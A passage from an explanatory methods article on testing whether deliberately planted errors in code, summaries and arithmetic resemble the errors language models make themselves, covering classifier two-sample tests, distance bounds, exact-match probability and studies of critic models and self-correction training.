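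Labelling mistakes usually shrink the measured distance, as long as the labellers make the same mistakes on both samples. If the invented team's labellers took a quarter of the logic errors for missing requirements, and a quarter of the missing requirements for logic errors, the measured distance would be 0.16 instead of 0.30. Mistakes that differ between the samples can raise or lower the distance. In one of Nguyen's collections, the share of errors that were missing punctuation was 16.89 percentage points higher among the synthetic errors than among the real ones. Software had labelled the real essays, while the model tagged its own errors as it wrote, sometimes wrongly. Nguyen couldn't tell whether the excess came from the automatic labels, the collection or the generating model.

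### Planted and real errors in summaries

*Annotating and Modeling Fine-grained Factuality in Summarization* (Goyal and Durrett, 2021) made an early comparison of this kind, using factual errors in summaries of news articles. It divided errors by whether they involved a named entity or quantity, an event, or another noun phrase, and split each group by whether the model had misread the article or added something new. It put everything else under "other". Goyal and Durrett labelled the errors themselves. On 50 summaries that both had labelled, they agreed on which passages were wrong 74% of the time, and on the type of error in 84% of the cases where both had marked the same passage, with neither figure corrected for chance.

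Goyal and Durrett labelled 100 summaries of BBC articles from the XSum collection, written by BART, then a leading summariser. They compared these with planted errors of two kinds: rules that swapped names, numbers or pronouns, and low-ranked paraphrases from another model, which are more likely to contain mistakes. In the BBC summaries, 60% of BART's errors added new information. In a second collection, from CNN and the Daily Mail, models mostly garbled events when they compressed or merged sentences. The rule-based errors included few misreadings of events, almost all of them swapped pronouns. Goyal and Durrett concluded from the graphs that planted errors don't reflect the real distribution, but they didn't report a distance or a test. They counted the share of summaries with each type of error. Since one summary can have several types, these shares don't add up to 100% and can't be used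 directly in the formulas above.

The mismatch made detectors trained on planted errors much less accurate on real ones. For the BBC articles, these detectors were right 94% to 98% of the time on new planted errors but only 51% to 54% on real errors, where guessing would give 50%. The best detector trained on 2,000 human-labelled summaries reached 79%. It scored only 56% on the CNN and Daily Mail summaries, so training on real errors can evidently work poorly too when they come from a different task.

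BART is long obsolete, but *Mycelium* (2026), a study of how researchers test for made-up claims in model output, still cautions that results on synthetic errors don't necessarily carry over to natural ones. Natural error rates also change as models improve. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations* (2026), 27% of GPT-4's attempts to annotate programs for formal checking contained syntax errors, compared with 1% of Claude Opus 4.5's.

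### Deliberate and accidental bugs

Sonwane and colleagues also compared the types of bugs that Claude Sonnet 4 introduced into software, either on instruction or by accident. A language model summarised bugs from all their datasets and grouped the summaries to arrive at ten types. A model then assigned each bug to one type. Most deliberate bugs involved either faulty tracking of a program's state or unintended changes to shared data. Accidental bugs were spread more evenly across the types and looked more like the bugs in two collections of human edits.

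The comparison is a chart, with no distance between the distributions, statistical test or measure of agreement between labellers. Its main finding is plausible, but the instructions may explain much of it. The prompt for deliberate bugs included instructions to focus on shared state and side effects, and suggestions such as global variables and shared references to an object. The two most common types are close to those described in the prompt. A different prompt might well have produced a different mix, so the chart is better evidence about this prompt than about deliberate bugs in general.

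The labelling also wasn't really blind, because the labelling model saw the code change behind each bug, and the size of the change could hint at the bug's origin. These changes averaged 4,376 tokens for accidental bugs and 435 for deliberate ones. Some labels also look doubtful. The published example of a bug in copying or changing shared data describes a test that fails because the colour contrast in a display style has improved, and nothing in the description points to copying or shared data. Human labels on even a hundred of the bugs would have shown how common such cases are.

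### When the counts match

Equal counts of each error type are weak evidence that planted errors resemble real ones if the injector was set up to produce those counts. *Investigating the Impact of Learner Errors on Social Bias* (2026) plants grammar and spelling mistakes in prompts. When it combines several types, it sets their relative frequencies to those found in real learners' writing, so the frequencies match by design. *Tricky²* (2026) used GPT-5 and a smaller OpenAI model to plant 8,808 bugs, with a prompt that listed bug types but gave no target numbers. Its counts at least show which types those models tend to plant.

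Even if planted and real errors of each type occurred equally often without anyone adjusting the counts, that wouldn't show that errors of the same type are alike. DebugBench, an older benchmark for which GPT-4 planted the bugs, covers 18 types, including faulty indexing and wrong conditions. Szalontai, Verebics and colleagues (2026), in *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking*, point out that some of its programs contain text revealing that a bug was planted. One program has a comment reading "Here is the bug", and another stores the text "bug introduction" in a variable called `unclosedString`. More than half of the Python programs (832 of 1,414) can't be parsed. A critic could find many of these bugs without understanding what the program is for, and adjusting the number of bugs per type wouldn't change that.

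Errors of one type can also be more varied in one sample than in the other. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) found that models' mistakes in mathematical solutions formed tight clusters of recurring errors, while people's mistakes were more scattered. If the same is true of code, contractors could plant the same number of logic errors as the generator makes and still miss the few that it makes repeatedly.

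## Testing whether a classifier can tell the two samples apart

Researchers have to compare the answers themselves to find out whether errors of the same type are alike. They can check very short answers for exact matches between planted and natural errors, as Wu and colleagues did with multiplication. Two flawed programs rarely match word for word, so code needs a different method. In a *classifier two-sample test*, a team trains a model to tell answers with planted errors from answers with natural ones, then checks whether it beats guessing on answers it hasn't seen. If both samples came from the same distribution, a classifier could beat guessing only by luck.

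The team doesn't have to decide in advance which features to compare, because the classifier learns them in training. But it may learn features that have nothing to do with errors, such as a contractor's habit of using double quotation marks, so the team has to spend much of its time finding out which features the classifier used.

### The test step by step

Statisticians have described such tests since at least 2003. Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016), in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, set out the procedure in five steps:

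1. Label every planted answer 1 and every natural answer 0, and pool them.
2. Shuffle the pool and split it into a training set and a held-out set.
3. Train a classifier on the training set to estimate the probability that an answer is planted.
4. Count an answer as planted if this probability is above ½, and calculate the share of held-out answers that the classifier gets right.
5. Compare this accuracy with what guessing would give.

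The team in the invented example again splits the answers by task. It holds out 100 planted and 100 natural answers, which leaves 300 planted and 200 natural ones for training.

If the two samples match, each verdict on a held-out answer is like a coin toss. For *n* held-out answers, the accuracy then has a mean of ½ and a variance of 1/(4*n*), and its distribution is close to normal when *n* is large. The team's classifier gets 136 of the 200 answers right, an accuracy of 0.68. That gives

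*z* = (0.68 − 0.50) / √(1/(4 × 200)) ≈ 5.1

Accuracy this high would occur by chance less than once in a million tests, so the samples differ.

Like the chi-square test, this formula assumes independent answers. If several answers come from the same task, the team can again use a permutation test, shuffling the labels within tasks, keeping the classifier's verdicts and recalculating the accuracy. The p-value is the share of shuffles with an accuracy at least as high as the real labels gave. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Pandeva, Bakker and colleagues, 2022) used 500 permutations for the tests it compared, which is enough for a 5% threshold but can't give a p-value much below 0.002. A small team may prefer cross-validation, in which every answer is held out once and used for training the rest of the time. It then has to retrain the classifier after each shuffle, because the verdicts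 are no longer independent of the labels.

Accuracy takes into account which side of the ½ cut-off a score falls on, but not how far it is from the cut-off. Grosso, Letizia and colleagues (2024), in *Goodness of fit by Neyman-Pearson testing*, point out that a classifier whose scores all lie on the same side of ½ gets a balanced accuracy of exactly 0.5, even if its scores are higher for one sample than for the other. The AUC (area under the ROC curve) avoids this problem. It is the probability that a randomly chosen planted answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen natural one, with ties counted as half. Its chance level is also 0.5, and the same permutation test works for it.

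### From accuracy to distance

Accuracy also gives information about the total variation distance between the samples. Balanced accuracy is the average of two shares: the planted answers that the classifier calls planted, and the natural answers that it calls natural. With 100 held-out answers of each kind, it equals ordinary accuracy. Let *A* be the set of all answers that the classifier would call planted. Then

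balanced accuracy = ½ [P(*A*) + 1 − Q(*A*)] = ½ + ½ [P(*A*) − Q(*A*)]

P(*A*) − Q(*A*) can be at most the total variation distance, TV. The best possible classifier, which calls an answer planted whenever it is more probable under P than under Q, reaches this maximum, so its balanced accuracy is

(1 + TV) / 2

A trained classifier can at best equal this, so

TV ≥ 2 × balanced accuracy − 1

For the invented team, the right-hand side is 2 × 0.68 − 1 = 0.36, which is the point estimate of the lower bound on the distance. With only 200 held-out answers, the 95% interval runs from about 0.62 to 0.74 for the accuracy and from about 0.23 to 0.49 for the lower bound.

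The mix of error types alone would give a classifier a balanced accuracy of 0.65. A classifier that knew only the types would do best by calling logic errors and edge cases planted and everything else natural. It would correctly label 70% of the planted answers and 60% of the natural ones. The average of these matches the formula, (1 + 0.30)/2, where 0.30 is the distance between the type mixes. Raab, Nowok and Dibben (2021), in *Assessing, Visualizing and Improving the Utility of Synthetic Data*, found the same connection when they compared confidential records with synthetic copies: the share of records that a model assigns to the correct source is usually a linear function of the absolute differences between the two tables.

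On 200 answers, the difference between 0.65 and 0.68 is only six answers. The test has shown that the samples differ, which the team already knew from the counts, but it hasn't shown that they differ in anything besides error type. To check for other differences, the team can take equal numbers of each type from both samples. The smaller count for each type sets the limit, so the team can use 90 logic errors, 60 cases of interface misuse, 40 missing requirements and 30 edge cases from each sample, for a total of 220 planted and 220 natural answers. Error type then can't help the classifier tell the samples apart, so any accuracy reliably above 0.50 must come from something else.

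The formula for the distance doesn't work with the AUC. For the classifier that knows only the types, the AUC would be 0.685, and the formula would give 2 × 0.685 − 1 = 0.37, which is more than the true distance of 0.30.

### Why chance-level accuracy doesn't prove a match

A classifier may fail to find a difference that exists. Bischoff, Darcher and colleagues (2024) showed this in *A Practical Guide to Sample-based Statistical Distances for Evaluating Generative Models*. They drew points from a mixture of bell curves, fitted a single bell curve to them, and compared the two distributions. The best possible accuracy, which they could calculate, was 0.65. A neural network trained on few samples scored 0.5, the accuracy expected for identical distributions, and a network with too few hidden units also scored about 0.5.

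An accuracy of 0.65 corresponds to a distance of 0.30, as large as the difference between the invented team's type mixes. The data had only two dimensions, so code and prose may well be harder to tell apart from their counterparts. In another of their experiments, also in two dimensions, the classifier found no difference with 50 samples of each kind, and the values stabilized at about 1,000 samples of each kind.

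Bischoff and colleagues warn that this makes the test easy to misuse. People who want their generated data to pass can get a good result by putting little effort into the classifier. Anyone who wants to show that their planted errors are realistic faces the same temptation.

Too few held-out answers can also cause a failure. Suppose the classifier's true accuracy is ½ + *ε*. Lopez-Paz and Oquab show that the probability of detecting the difference is approximately

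Φ((*ε*√*n* − *z*/2) / √(¼ − *ε*²))

Here Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and *z* is 1.645 for a test at the 5% level. This gives the following values:

| True accuracy | Distance is at least | Chance of detection with 200 held-out answers | Held-out answers needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.52 | 0.04 | 14% | about 3,900 |
| 0.55 | 0.10 | 41% | about 620 |
| 0.60 | 0.20 | 89% | about 150 |
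| 0.65 | 0.30 | over 99% | about 70 |

To have a good chance of detecting an accuracy of 0.55, the invented team would need about 310 held-out natural errors, more than it has. Holding out more answers also leaves fewer for training. Flexible classifiers find complicated patterns that simple ones miss, but they need more training data. The team can try several classifiers and choose one by cross-validation within the training set. If it instead chose the one that did best on the held-out answers, its accuracy estimate would be too high.

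A team can check that the classifier is strong enough by testing whether it finds a difference they already know about. In the example, a classifier that reads the whole answer should reach at least 0.65, because the error types alone are enough to get that score. If it scores 0.55, it is too weak, and its failure to separate samples with matching error types would be little evidence that the samples are alike.

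The test gives only a lower bound on the distance, so it cannot show that the distance is small. An upper bound would be useful because it would limit how far a critic's detection rates on the two samples can differ.

High accuracy is also easy to misread. Bischoff and colleagues shifted one distribution by a quarter of a standard deviation in every dimension. The shift was barely visible in any single dimension, but the classifier told the distributions apart more easily as the number of dimensions grew. They also fitted two models to images of the handwritten digit 1. One model's images looked clearly more realistic than the other's, yet the classifier separated both sets from the real images with an accuracy of 1.0. Small differences can add up across the many features of code, so an accuracy near 1.0 doesn't mean that planted errors are useless. Accuracy also can't show which of two injectors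 is better if both get the same score.

### Unequal samples and repeated tests

If the team tested on all its 400 planted and 300 natural answers, a classifier that called everything planted would be right 57% of the time. Its balanced accuracy would be 50%, the same as guessing at random. In training, the team should give natural answers more weight so that both samples count equally.

Planted errors are cheap, so it is tempting to make many more of them. Grosso and colleagues, who work on detecting anomalies in data from particle colliders, found that the test became more sensitive when one sample was larger, but that the gain levelled off once it was about five times the size of the other. A rough calculation agrees with this. If *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of held-out planted and natural answers, chance variation in balanced accuracy has a standard deviation of at most

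¼ √(1/*n*₁ + 1/*n*₂)

With 100 natural answers, the standard deviation is 0.035 for 100 planted ones, 0.027 for 500, and 0.025 for an unlimited number. Reducing it below 0.025 would require more natural answers.

Grosso and colleagues also warn against confusing accuracy with the p-value. On 2,000 held-out answers, an accuracy of 0.53 is significant at the 1% level, but it only implies a distance of at least 0.06. Raab and colleagues don't run significance tests on synthetic data, because they don't believe that any real data come exactly from a model. Planted errors probably don't match model errors exactly either, so the accuracy and its interval are more informative than the result of a significance test.

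Testing repeatedly makes false alarms more likely. If the contractors deliver ten batches that all match the natural errors, and the team tests each one separately at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%. Repeated tests on a growing sample also produce too many false alarms, but fewer than this, because the tests share data.

Pandeva and colleagues designed a test called E-C2ST that people can repeat as often as they like. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the samples match:

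1. Train the classifier on all earlier batches.
2. For each answer in the new batch, take the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label and divide it by that label's share of the batch.
3. Multiply these ratios together, and multiply the result by the product from earlier batches.
4. If the total reaches 20, conclude at the 5% level that the samples differ. Otherwise, add the batch to the training data and wait for the next one.

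If there is no difference between the planted and natural answers, the chance that the total reaches 20 is at most 5%, however many batches arrive. Suppose a batch has 50 planted and 50 natural answers, and the classifier always gives a probability of 0.6 to the label it picks. Each correct guess multiplies the total by 0.6/0.5 = 1.2, and each wrong one multiplies it by 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. The total grows by a factor of about 190 if 68 of the 100 guesses are correct, and shrinks to 0.13 of its previous value if 50 are.

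In a test on photographs of faces with positive and negative expressions, ordinary classifier tests detected the difference more often when there were few samples, but as the number of samples grew, E-C2ST was the first to reach a 100% detection rate. On images of digits, very small batches made E-C2ST less sensitive, probably because the network trained badly on them. A team that has one fixed sample and plans to test it once gains little from using E-C2ST instead of an ordinary classifier test.

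### Finding out what the classifier uses

Lopez-Paz and Oquab suggest looking at the classifier's scores for individual answers. The answers that it classified correctly with the most confidence show where the samples differ most, and reading twenty of them may be enough to spot a comment that gives the planted bug away. (The same scores can also serve to reweight the planted errors.)

Simple features such as answer length, number of comments and quotation mark style are worth comparing before training a classifier. Raab and colleagues found it hard to interpret how their classifiers worked, and recommend comparing variables one at a time, then in pairs. In one synthetic survey, the mismatch in body weight was about 53 times what a correct model would be expected to produce, because the synthetic data had too many missing weights. No other variable exceeded three times the expected mismatch.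 In *BugPilot*, the length of the change alone would probably have separated most accidental bugs from deliberate ones.

Four further comparisons help to separate the error from its surroundings.

The team masks the error by replacing the faulty passage in every answer with the same placeholder, then trains the classifier again. If the accuracy stays at 0.68, the rest of the answer contains enough clues to tell the two samples apart. This is quite possible, because a planted error sits in an otherwise correct answer, while a generator that misinterprets a task may write odd code throughout. The team should leave missing requirements out of this comparison because they have no faulty passage to mask. They are far more common among the natural errors, so the absence of a placeholder would itself be a clue.

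Contractors may leave traces just by editing. To check, the team asks them to change correct answers without changing what the code does, for instance by renaming a variable. It then gives the original classifier both these answers and untouched correct ones. If the edited answers get clearly higher scores, the classifier has learned to recognise editing. The team can then have contractors make similar harmless edits to the natural flawed answers, so that both samples have been edited, and test again whether a classifier can tell them apart. Running all the code through an automatic formatter removes differences in spacing, but not in names or comments.

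The invented team also runs the test on natural errors alone, splitting them at random into two halves. Bischoff and colleagues use this kind of comparison as a baseline because the raw values of such measures are hard to interpret. Over many random splits, the accuracy should average about 0.50. If it doesn't, the procedure has a fault, such as the same answers appearing in both the training set and the held-out set. The team can also compare natural errors from failing tests with those from rater reports. A high accuracy there would show that the collection method strongly affects the sample.

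To have a baseline for the classifier's accuracy, the team can give a second model the same tasks and collect its natural errors in the same way. Suppose a classifier trained on samples of the same size tells the two models' errors apart with an accuracy of 0.75. If the accuracy for planted errors is 0.68, they are closer by this measure to the generator's own errors than the second model's errors are. The two models may also differ in coding style, which would make their errors easier to tell apart and the baseline too lenient. An earlier version of the same generator would probably give a stricter baseline.

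These comparisons matter because the classifier may rely on features that don't affect whether a critic detects an error. If the classifier relies on quotation marks, removing the difference is easy and will hardly change the critic's detection rate. If it relies on whether a reader needs the task to see the error, as with `< end` and the shortened loop, the critic's detection rate on planted errors is probably a poor estimate of its rate on the errors models make.

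### CriticGPT's discriminators

McAleese and colleagues also trained classifiers, which they call discriminators, on planted errors. These language models received pairs of good and bad code and estimated the probability that each piece was good. The researchers added a large amount of good and bad code from other sources and adjusted the mixture for the best performance on tampered code. Small models performed poorly, and performance improved smoothly with size.

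This was a reasonable way to check that no trivial cue revealed the inserted bugs. But the discriminators separated tampered code from good code, while a test of realism has to separate tampered code from code with natural bugs. If contractors planted exactly the bugs that ChatGPT makes, a discriminator would still do very well if those bugs were easy to see. It might do badly on subtle bugs, even ones that ChatGPT would never make.

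McAleese and colleagues also wanted to use the discriminators to measure a gap that Saunders and colleagues had asked about, between recognising a poor answer and pointing out its flaws, in CriticGPT. They found that a discriminator's score was a poor guide to how well a critic would do. In the 10% of cases where the largest discriminator was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the inserted bug about 54% of the time. So when a discriminator misclassified the code, models of the same family could sometimes still detect the bug.

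OpenAI's two test sets, one of inserted bugs and one of detected bugs, would have allowed the right comparison, although detection bias would have affected the result.

### Comparing errors with errors

*Validation of Simulation-Based Testing* (Rosenzweig, Brito and colleagues, 2021), a study from self-driving car research, is an early example of the right contrast because it compares errors with other errors. It examines whether a network that divides street scenes into regions such as road, car and pedestrian makes similar mistakes on synthetic and real images. The network made all of these mistakes itself, so none were planted.

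For each set of real images, the researchers generated synthetic ones with the same layout. They then described every region in the network's output by 35 numbers, such as its size and how uncertain the network was along its edge. A program that learns simple rules guessed from these numbers whether a region came from a real or a synthetic image. They ran it on all regions and then only on errors, defined as regions that did not overlap the correct ones.

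The rules were quite accurate, and on average more accurate on errors than on all regions. Better synthetic images made the task harder. Rules with a single condition worked best. In the smaller dataset, these rules mostly concerned the edges of regions, possibly because the image generator had trouble with edges.

Rosenzweig and colleagues report ordinary accuracy, so part of the high accuracy on errors could come from unequal numbers of errors in the two groups. They also split the regions at random, so regions from the same image can appear in both training and testing. Still, the study shows why errors are worth testing separately, because the team would have underestimated how different the mistakes were if it had looked only at the full output.

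The synthetic images were of some use despite this result. The network's scores on real and synthetic versions of the same scene had a correlation of 0.7 for both cars and pedestrians, but only 0.40 to 0.46 for the average over all classes. Rosenzweig and colleagues conclude that practical testing may not require closing the gap completely.

### People and language models as judges

Human judges can also be used in place of a classifier. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), two annotators judged whether programs with errors came from students or from Claude Sonnet 4 imitating student mistakes. For each of 37 problems, the researchers took six programs of each kind, 444 in total, and removed any information about their source. The annotators also sorted the errors into eight types and rated their plausibility on a five-point scale.

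A team comparing planted and natural errors could copy much of this design. The annotators first resolved their disagreements and wrote down definitions, for example of how a boundary error differs from a faulty condition. Rating plausibility separately is also sensible, because an error can be plausible for a student even when something else in the program reveals its origin. However, the annotators divided the final set between them, so each program in it got only one verdict, and these verdicts can't show how often two people would agree. They also judged who wrote the whole program, which they could do from its style without considering the error. The errors being imitated were students', so the results wouldn't show whether planted errors resemble a model's own.

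A human judge's accuracy can be tested the same way as a trained classifier's. With 200 planted and 200 natural answers, a judge has to get about 54% right to beat chance at the 5% level. A lower score shows only that this judge couldn't tell the samples apart. People can explain their verdicts, but they may miss small differences in frequency that a classifier would pick up from hundreds of examples.

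A language model can also act as the judge if its prompt includes a few labelled answers of each kind, which takes less data than training a classifier. With 20 planted and 20 natural answers in the prompt, the invented team could test on the other 660, if it didn't use them to improve the prompt. The team should avoid a judge from the same family as the generator or the injector, or at least try a second judge, because a model may recognise its own way of writing code. The harmless edits and the masked errors are as necessary here as with a trained classifier. A judge's explanation is a useful hint about what to check, but it may not be the real reason for the verdict.

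## Checking whether the injector produces the model's own errors

A classifier compares two finished samples. A team that can run its injector and generator as often as it likes can also check whether the injector would have produced the generator's errors, and whether the generator would have produced the planted ones.

### Two directions of comparison

The context *c* of an error is the task and the part of the answer before the error. If the injector plants an error after *c*, the error is *e* with probability *p*(*e* | *c*). The generator writes the same text after *c* with probability *q*(*e* | *c*).

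The team estimates the *exact-match probability*, *p*, by cutting a naturally flawed answer off just before the error, having the injector plant an error there many times, and calculating the share of draws that are identical to the generator's error. *Coverage* is the share of natural errors that the injector produces at least once in a stated number of draws. A set of rules can produce thousands of draws with almost no computation, and the team can often calculate *p* directly from the rules. Contractors can't plant 10,000 bugs in one answer, and for code the team would also need a looser definition of a match, such as failing the same tests.

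An injector can have high coverage and still plant errors that the generator would never make. Suppose the only error a generator makes on a certain sum is to omit a particular carry. An injector that produces this error with probability 0.0003 will almost certainly produce it at least once in 10,000 draws, but 99.97% of the errors it plants in that sum will be ones the generator never makes.

To find such errors, the team has to start from the planted errors and measure how probable they are under the generator. A language model gives a probability to each token, so the log probability of an error is a sum over its tokens:

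log *q*(*e* | *c*) = Σᵢ log *q*(*e*ᵢ | *c*, *e*₁, …, *e*ᵢ₋₁)

This requires the generator's probabilities for text it didn't write. Anyone who has the model's weights can calculate them, but providers of hosted models often don't supply them. The team can instead sample many continuations of *c* from the generator. If the planted error never appears in 1,000 continuations, its probability is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence. This limit is rough, and many natural errors may also be that rare.

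Longer errors have lower probabilities simply because they contain more tokens, so the team should compare planted errors with natural ones of similar length. It can also compare the probability of the planted text with that of the correct text it replaced. In the invented example, the code model might give `< end` a probability of 0.08 where the correct answer has `<= end`, but give the shortened loop a probability of 0.00001, which would make the loop a poor imitation of this model's errors.

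An injector that planted `< end` at every opportunity would score well on this measure and still miss most of the generator's other errors. Missing requirements are also hard to score, because they have no text of their own.

People who evaluate image generators make the same distinction. *Assessing Generative Models via Precision and Recall* (2018) separates recall, which drops when a generator misses part of the real data, from precision, which drops when it produces unrealistic data. *Distributional Evaluation of Generative Models via Relative Density Ratio* (2025) combines the two by giving each point a ratio that is near 0 where the generator produces unrealistic items and near 2 where it misses real ones. A team that knows both *p* and *q* could calculate a similar ratio for each error.

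*RealMath-Eval* contains a rough example of scoring errors by likelihood. The researchers ran a small open model, Qwen3-8B, on faulty mathematical solutions and recorded, at each step, the highest probability it gave to any token of the next step. The score was about 0.11 for errors by school students and 0.33 for errors by models told to write like students. Gemini 3 Pro's grades were off by two points or more for 28.7% of the students' solutions and 12.8% of the models', so predictable errors aren't always harder for a model to judge. But the probabilities came from Qwen3-8B rather than from the many different writers of the solutions, and the highest probability of any one token isn't the probability of the whole step. The researchers also calculated perplexity, a standard measure based on all the tokens, and the models' errors were more predictable by that measure too.

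### How Wu and colleagues built their injector

Wu and colleagues' December 2025 study is the most direct test of whether high coverage is enough. They tried to teach three small models to correct themselves without reinforcement learning: Qwen2.5-Math (1.5 billion parameters), gemma-3 and Llama-3.2 (1 billion each). The tasks were multiplying two four-digit numbers and solving 4×4 Sudokus.

For each model and task, the researchers trained one version only on correct worked solutions. They trained a second version on a set in which 20% of the solutions contained one to four planted errors at random steps. The words "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step followed each error. They trained this version to produce the admission and the correction, but not the error.

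To design the multiplication injector, the researchers trained Qwen2.5 and gemma-2 on correct solutions, read through the errors both models made, and settled on six rules for planting errors. Half of the errors planted in additions were wrong carries, in columns that added up to 9 or 10. The other rules changed one digit, changed one digit by at most 2, replaced two neighbouring digits, or added or subtracted a random number of up to 10 or up to 100. The researchers set the frequencies of these rules by trial and error to get the best final accuracy from gemma-2, not to reproduce the frequencies of natural errors.

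For Sudoku, half of the planted errors were invalid moves, and the other half placed a number in a cell where other numbers were still possible. Invalid moves alone hadn't taught the models to correct anything.

Wu and colleagues also tried prompting language models to plant the errors. In early experiments, the models often stated in their output that they were making a mistake, or made one that looked unnatural.

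### Coverage and exact matches

To check the multiplication injector, the researchers collected 100 solutions with calculation errors from each model trained on correct solutions. They cut each solution off just before its first error and drew 10,000 planted errors for that step. Coverage was 95.3% for Qwen2.5, 99.0% for gemma-3 and 96.0% for Llama-3.2. The Qwen2.5 figure can't be based on exactly 100 errors, since 95.3% of 100 isn't a whole number. With so few errors, the differences between the models' figures could easily be due to chance.

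An error with exact-match probability *p* appears at least once in *n* draws with probability

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

| Exact-match probability | 10 draws | 100 draws | 10,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 80% | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 63% | over 99% |
| 0.0003 | 0.3% | 3% | 95% |

With 10,000 draws, coverage hardly distinguishes an error that the injector plants constantly from one that it plants three times in 10,000. For additions, one of the injector's six rules, applied 20% of the time, replaces two neighbouring digits. A seven-digit sum has six pairs of neighbouring digits, and each pair can take 100 values, so this rule produces any particular change to a pair with probability 0.20 × 1/6 × 1/100, or about 0.0003. The injector therefore covers almost every possible slip in two neighbouring digits, whether or not a model would make it.

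The exact-match probabilities are better evidence. About 70% of Qwen2.5's errors and 30% of gemma-3's had a probability above 15% under the injector. Only the injector's carry rule can give a single wrong answer that much probability, because its other rules spread theirs over dozens or hundreds of answers. Most of Qwen2.5's errors must therefore have been wrong carries of the kind the injector planted, while most of gemma-3's were errors it planted much less often.

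In training, the models mostly saw errors similar to their own, but in other multiplication problems. Wu and colleagues go too far in concluding that the models often saw their exact errors. They measured the match at the steps where the models had gone wrong, but there are 81 million possible problems, so few of the ones they measured would have come up in training.

### What the trained models recognised

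To test the models trained on planted errors, the researchers cut solutions off just after the first error and had each model continue them. They counted an error as recognised if the model's next words were the admission of a mistake, and as corrected if the right step followed.

| Model and task | Recognised, planted errors | Recognised, natural errors |
|---|---|---|
| gemma-3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
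| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |

Qwen2.5 also corrected 99% of the planted multiplication errors but only 40% of the natural ones. In a quarter of its failures on natural errors, it repeated the error. Training on planted errors raised final accuracy by less than 5% in multiplication. In Sudoku, accuracy rose by roughly 10% for Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2 but did not rise for gemma-3.

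The multiplication results show that a model can fail to recognise natural errors even when the injector covers nearly all of them. The Sudoku result isn't evidence of this, because the researchers measured coverage only for multiplication, and the Sudoku injector may have missed many of the models' own errors.

Qwen2.5 had the lowest coverage of the three models, but its exact-match probabilities were higher than gemma-3's and it recognised far more of its natural errors. This fits the idea that frequency matters more than coverage. However, two models are weak evidence, and Qwen2.5 is a specialised mathematics model, so it may be better at checking sums for other reasons.

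The natural errors also came from the version of each model trained on correct solutions, and the version under test may make somewhat different errors. These results are for models that check their own work, and a separate critic with different weaknesses might lose less.

### Why the models missed natural errors

Wu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between planted and natural errors. They argue that natural errors depend on the context and on the model's own weaknesses, so a model has to train on errors very close to its own. This is plausible, but they didn't measure how probable the planted errors were under the models, which would have been the most direct check. Many probably had a very low probability, because the injector chose steps at random and Qwen2.5 must have got nearly every step right to solve 92% of the multiplication problems after training on correct solutions.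 The researchers also tried more complicated ways of choosing the steps, but these didn't improve the results.

The difficulty of the step could explain much of the drop, whatever the error looks like. A model can catch a planted error by working out the right answer and comparing the two, but natural errors occur where it gets the answer wrong. In *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues, 2026), Gemma 3 27B judged answers to 1,929 trivia questions. It accepted 59% of its own wrong answers, 31% of plausible wrong answers written by GPT-4o, 11% of clearly wrong answers on the same topic, and 2% of answers to unrelated questions. The model had probably answered most of these questions correctly itself, so it could often compare a planted answer with the right one. The gap appeared even though nobody had trained the model on planted errors.

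*Physics of Language Models* (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) found something similar in an older experiment on very small models trained on correct solutions to artificial arithmetic stories. From a model's internal state, a simple classifier could tell with 99% accuracy whether the model had the information to calculate a given quantity next. When the model had just mistakenly chosen a quantity it couldn't yet calculate, the classifier detected this only about 60% of the time. Natural errors are a selected group because they include only the cases where any information the model had about the right answer didn't prevent it from writing the wrong one.

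The models may also have learned a shortcut. Kumaran and colleagues cite work by Bertolazzi and others, who found that models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters detect planted arithmetic errors largely by checking whether the digits in the text match. Such a check might catch a random digit more easily than an error the model's own calculation produced.

To separate some of these explanations, the researchers could also plant errors at the steps where the model goes wrong, using a different wrong answer from the one it gave. If the model missed these errors too, the main cause would be the difficulty of the step. If it caught them, the cause would be something about its own errors. The invented team could do the same with code by planting bugs in the passages where its generator tends to fail, since its two samples are currently matched by task but not by location within the answer.

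### Later experiments

Nobody appears to have published a direct replication of the study, but other experiments are relevant to its explanation. For models that call software tools, *Robust Tool Use via Fission-GRPO* (2026) also argues that errors collected in advance stop matching those the model makes as it learns. The paper's method therefore generates errors during training.

Two other papers suggest that using the model's own errors isn't enough. In a pilot for *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026), researchers trained Qwen3 models on verified corrections that began from faulty partial solutions. The models became better at predicting corrections to new problems, but they didn't reliably recover from errors when they wrote the solution themselves. The pilot used only 100 training questions for one model and 82 for the other. *Correcting or Continuing?*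 (2026) describes a model that learned to imitate a teacher's continuations of the model's own partial solutions. The model came to match the teacher more closely, but its accuracy on new problems dropped, possibly because a teacher that continues from a wrong step reinforces the mistake.

Planted errors can also work better than they did for Wu and colleagues. When Ye and colleagues included planted errors and their corrections in a model's initial training, its accuracy on one set of hard problems rose from 78% to about 95%. They made each error by picking uniformly at random from the quantities that couldn't yet be calculated. Trying to calculate a quantity too early is the most common type of mistake on these problems. The same data didn't help much when they used it after the initial training to train only a small set of added weights. Retraining all the weights did work, but needed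 about as much computation as the initial training. The amount and stage of training may therefore matter, as well as how closely the planted errors match the model's own. The gains in final accuracy don't show how many of its own errors the model caught.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) used reinforcement learning, which Wu and colleagues had set out to avoid. Adding planted errors to this training raised accuracy by 43% on average when the conversation already contained wrong answers in the model's turns, but the models didn't necessarily get better at correcting themselves over several turns. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) found a similar result after training Llama-3.1-8B on invented examples of self-correction. The model tried to correct itself more often, but its attempts weren't more likely to succeed. However, the researchers in that experiment were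 manipulating the model's internal state to push it off topic, and they continued while it tried to recover.

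## Comparing how planted and real faults behave under test

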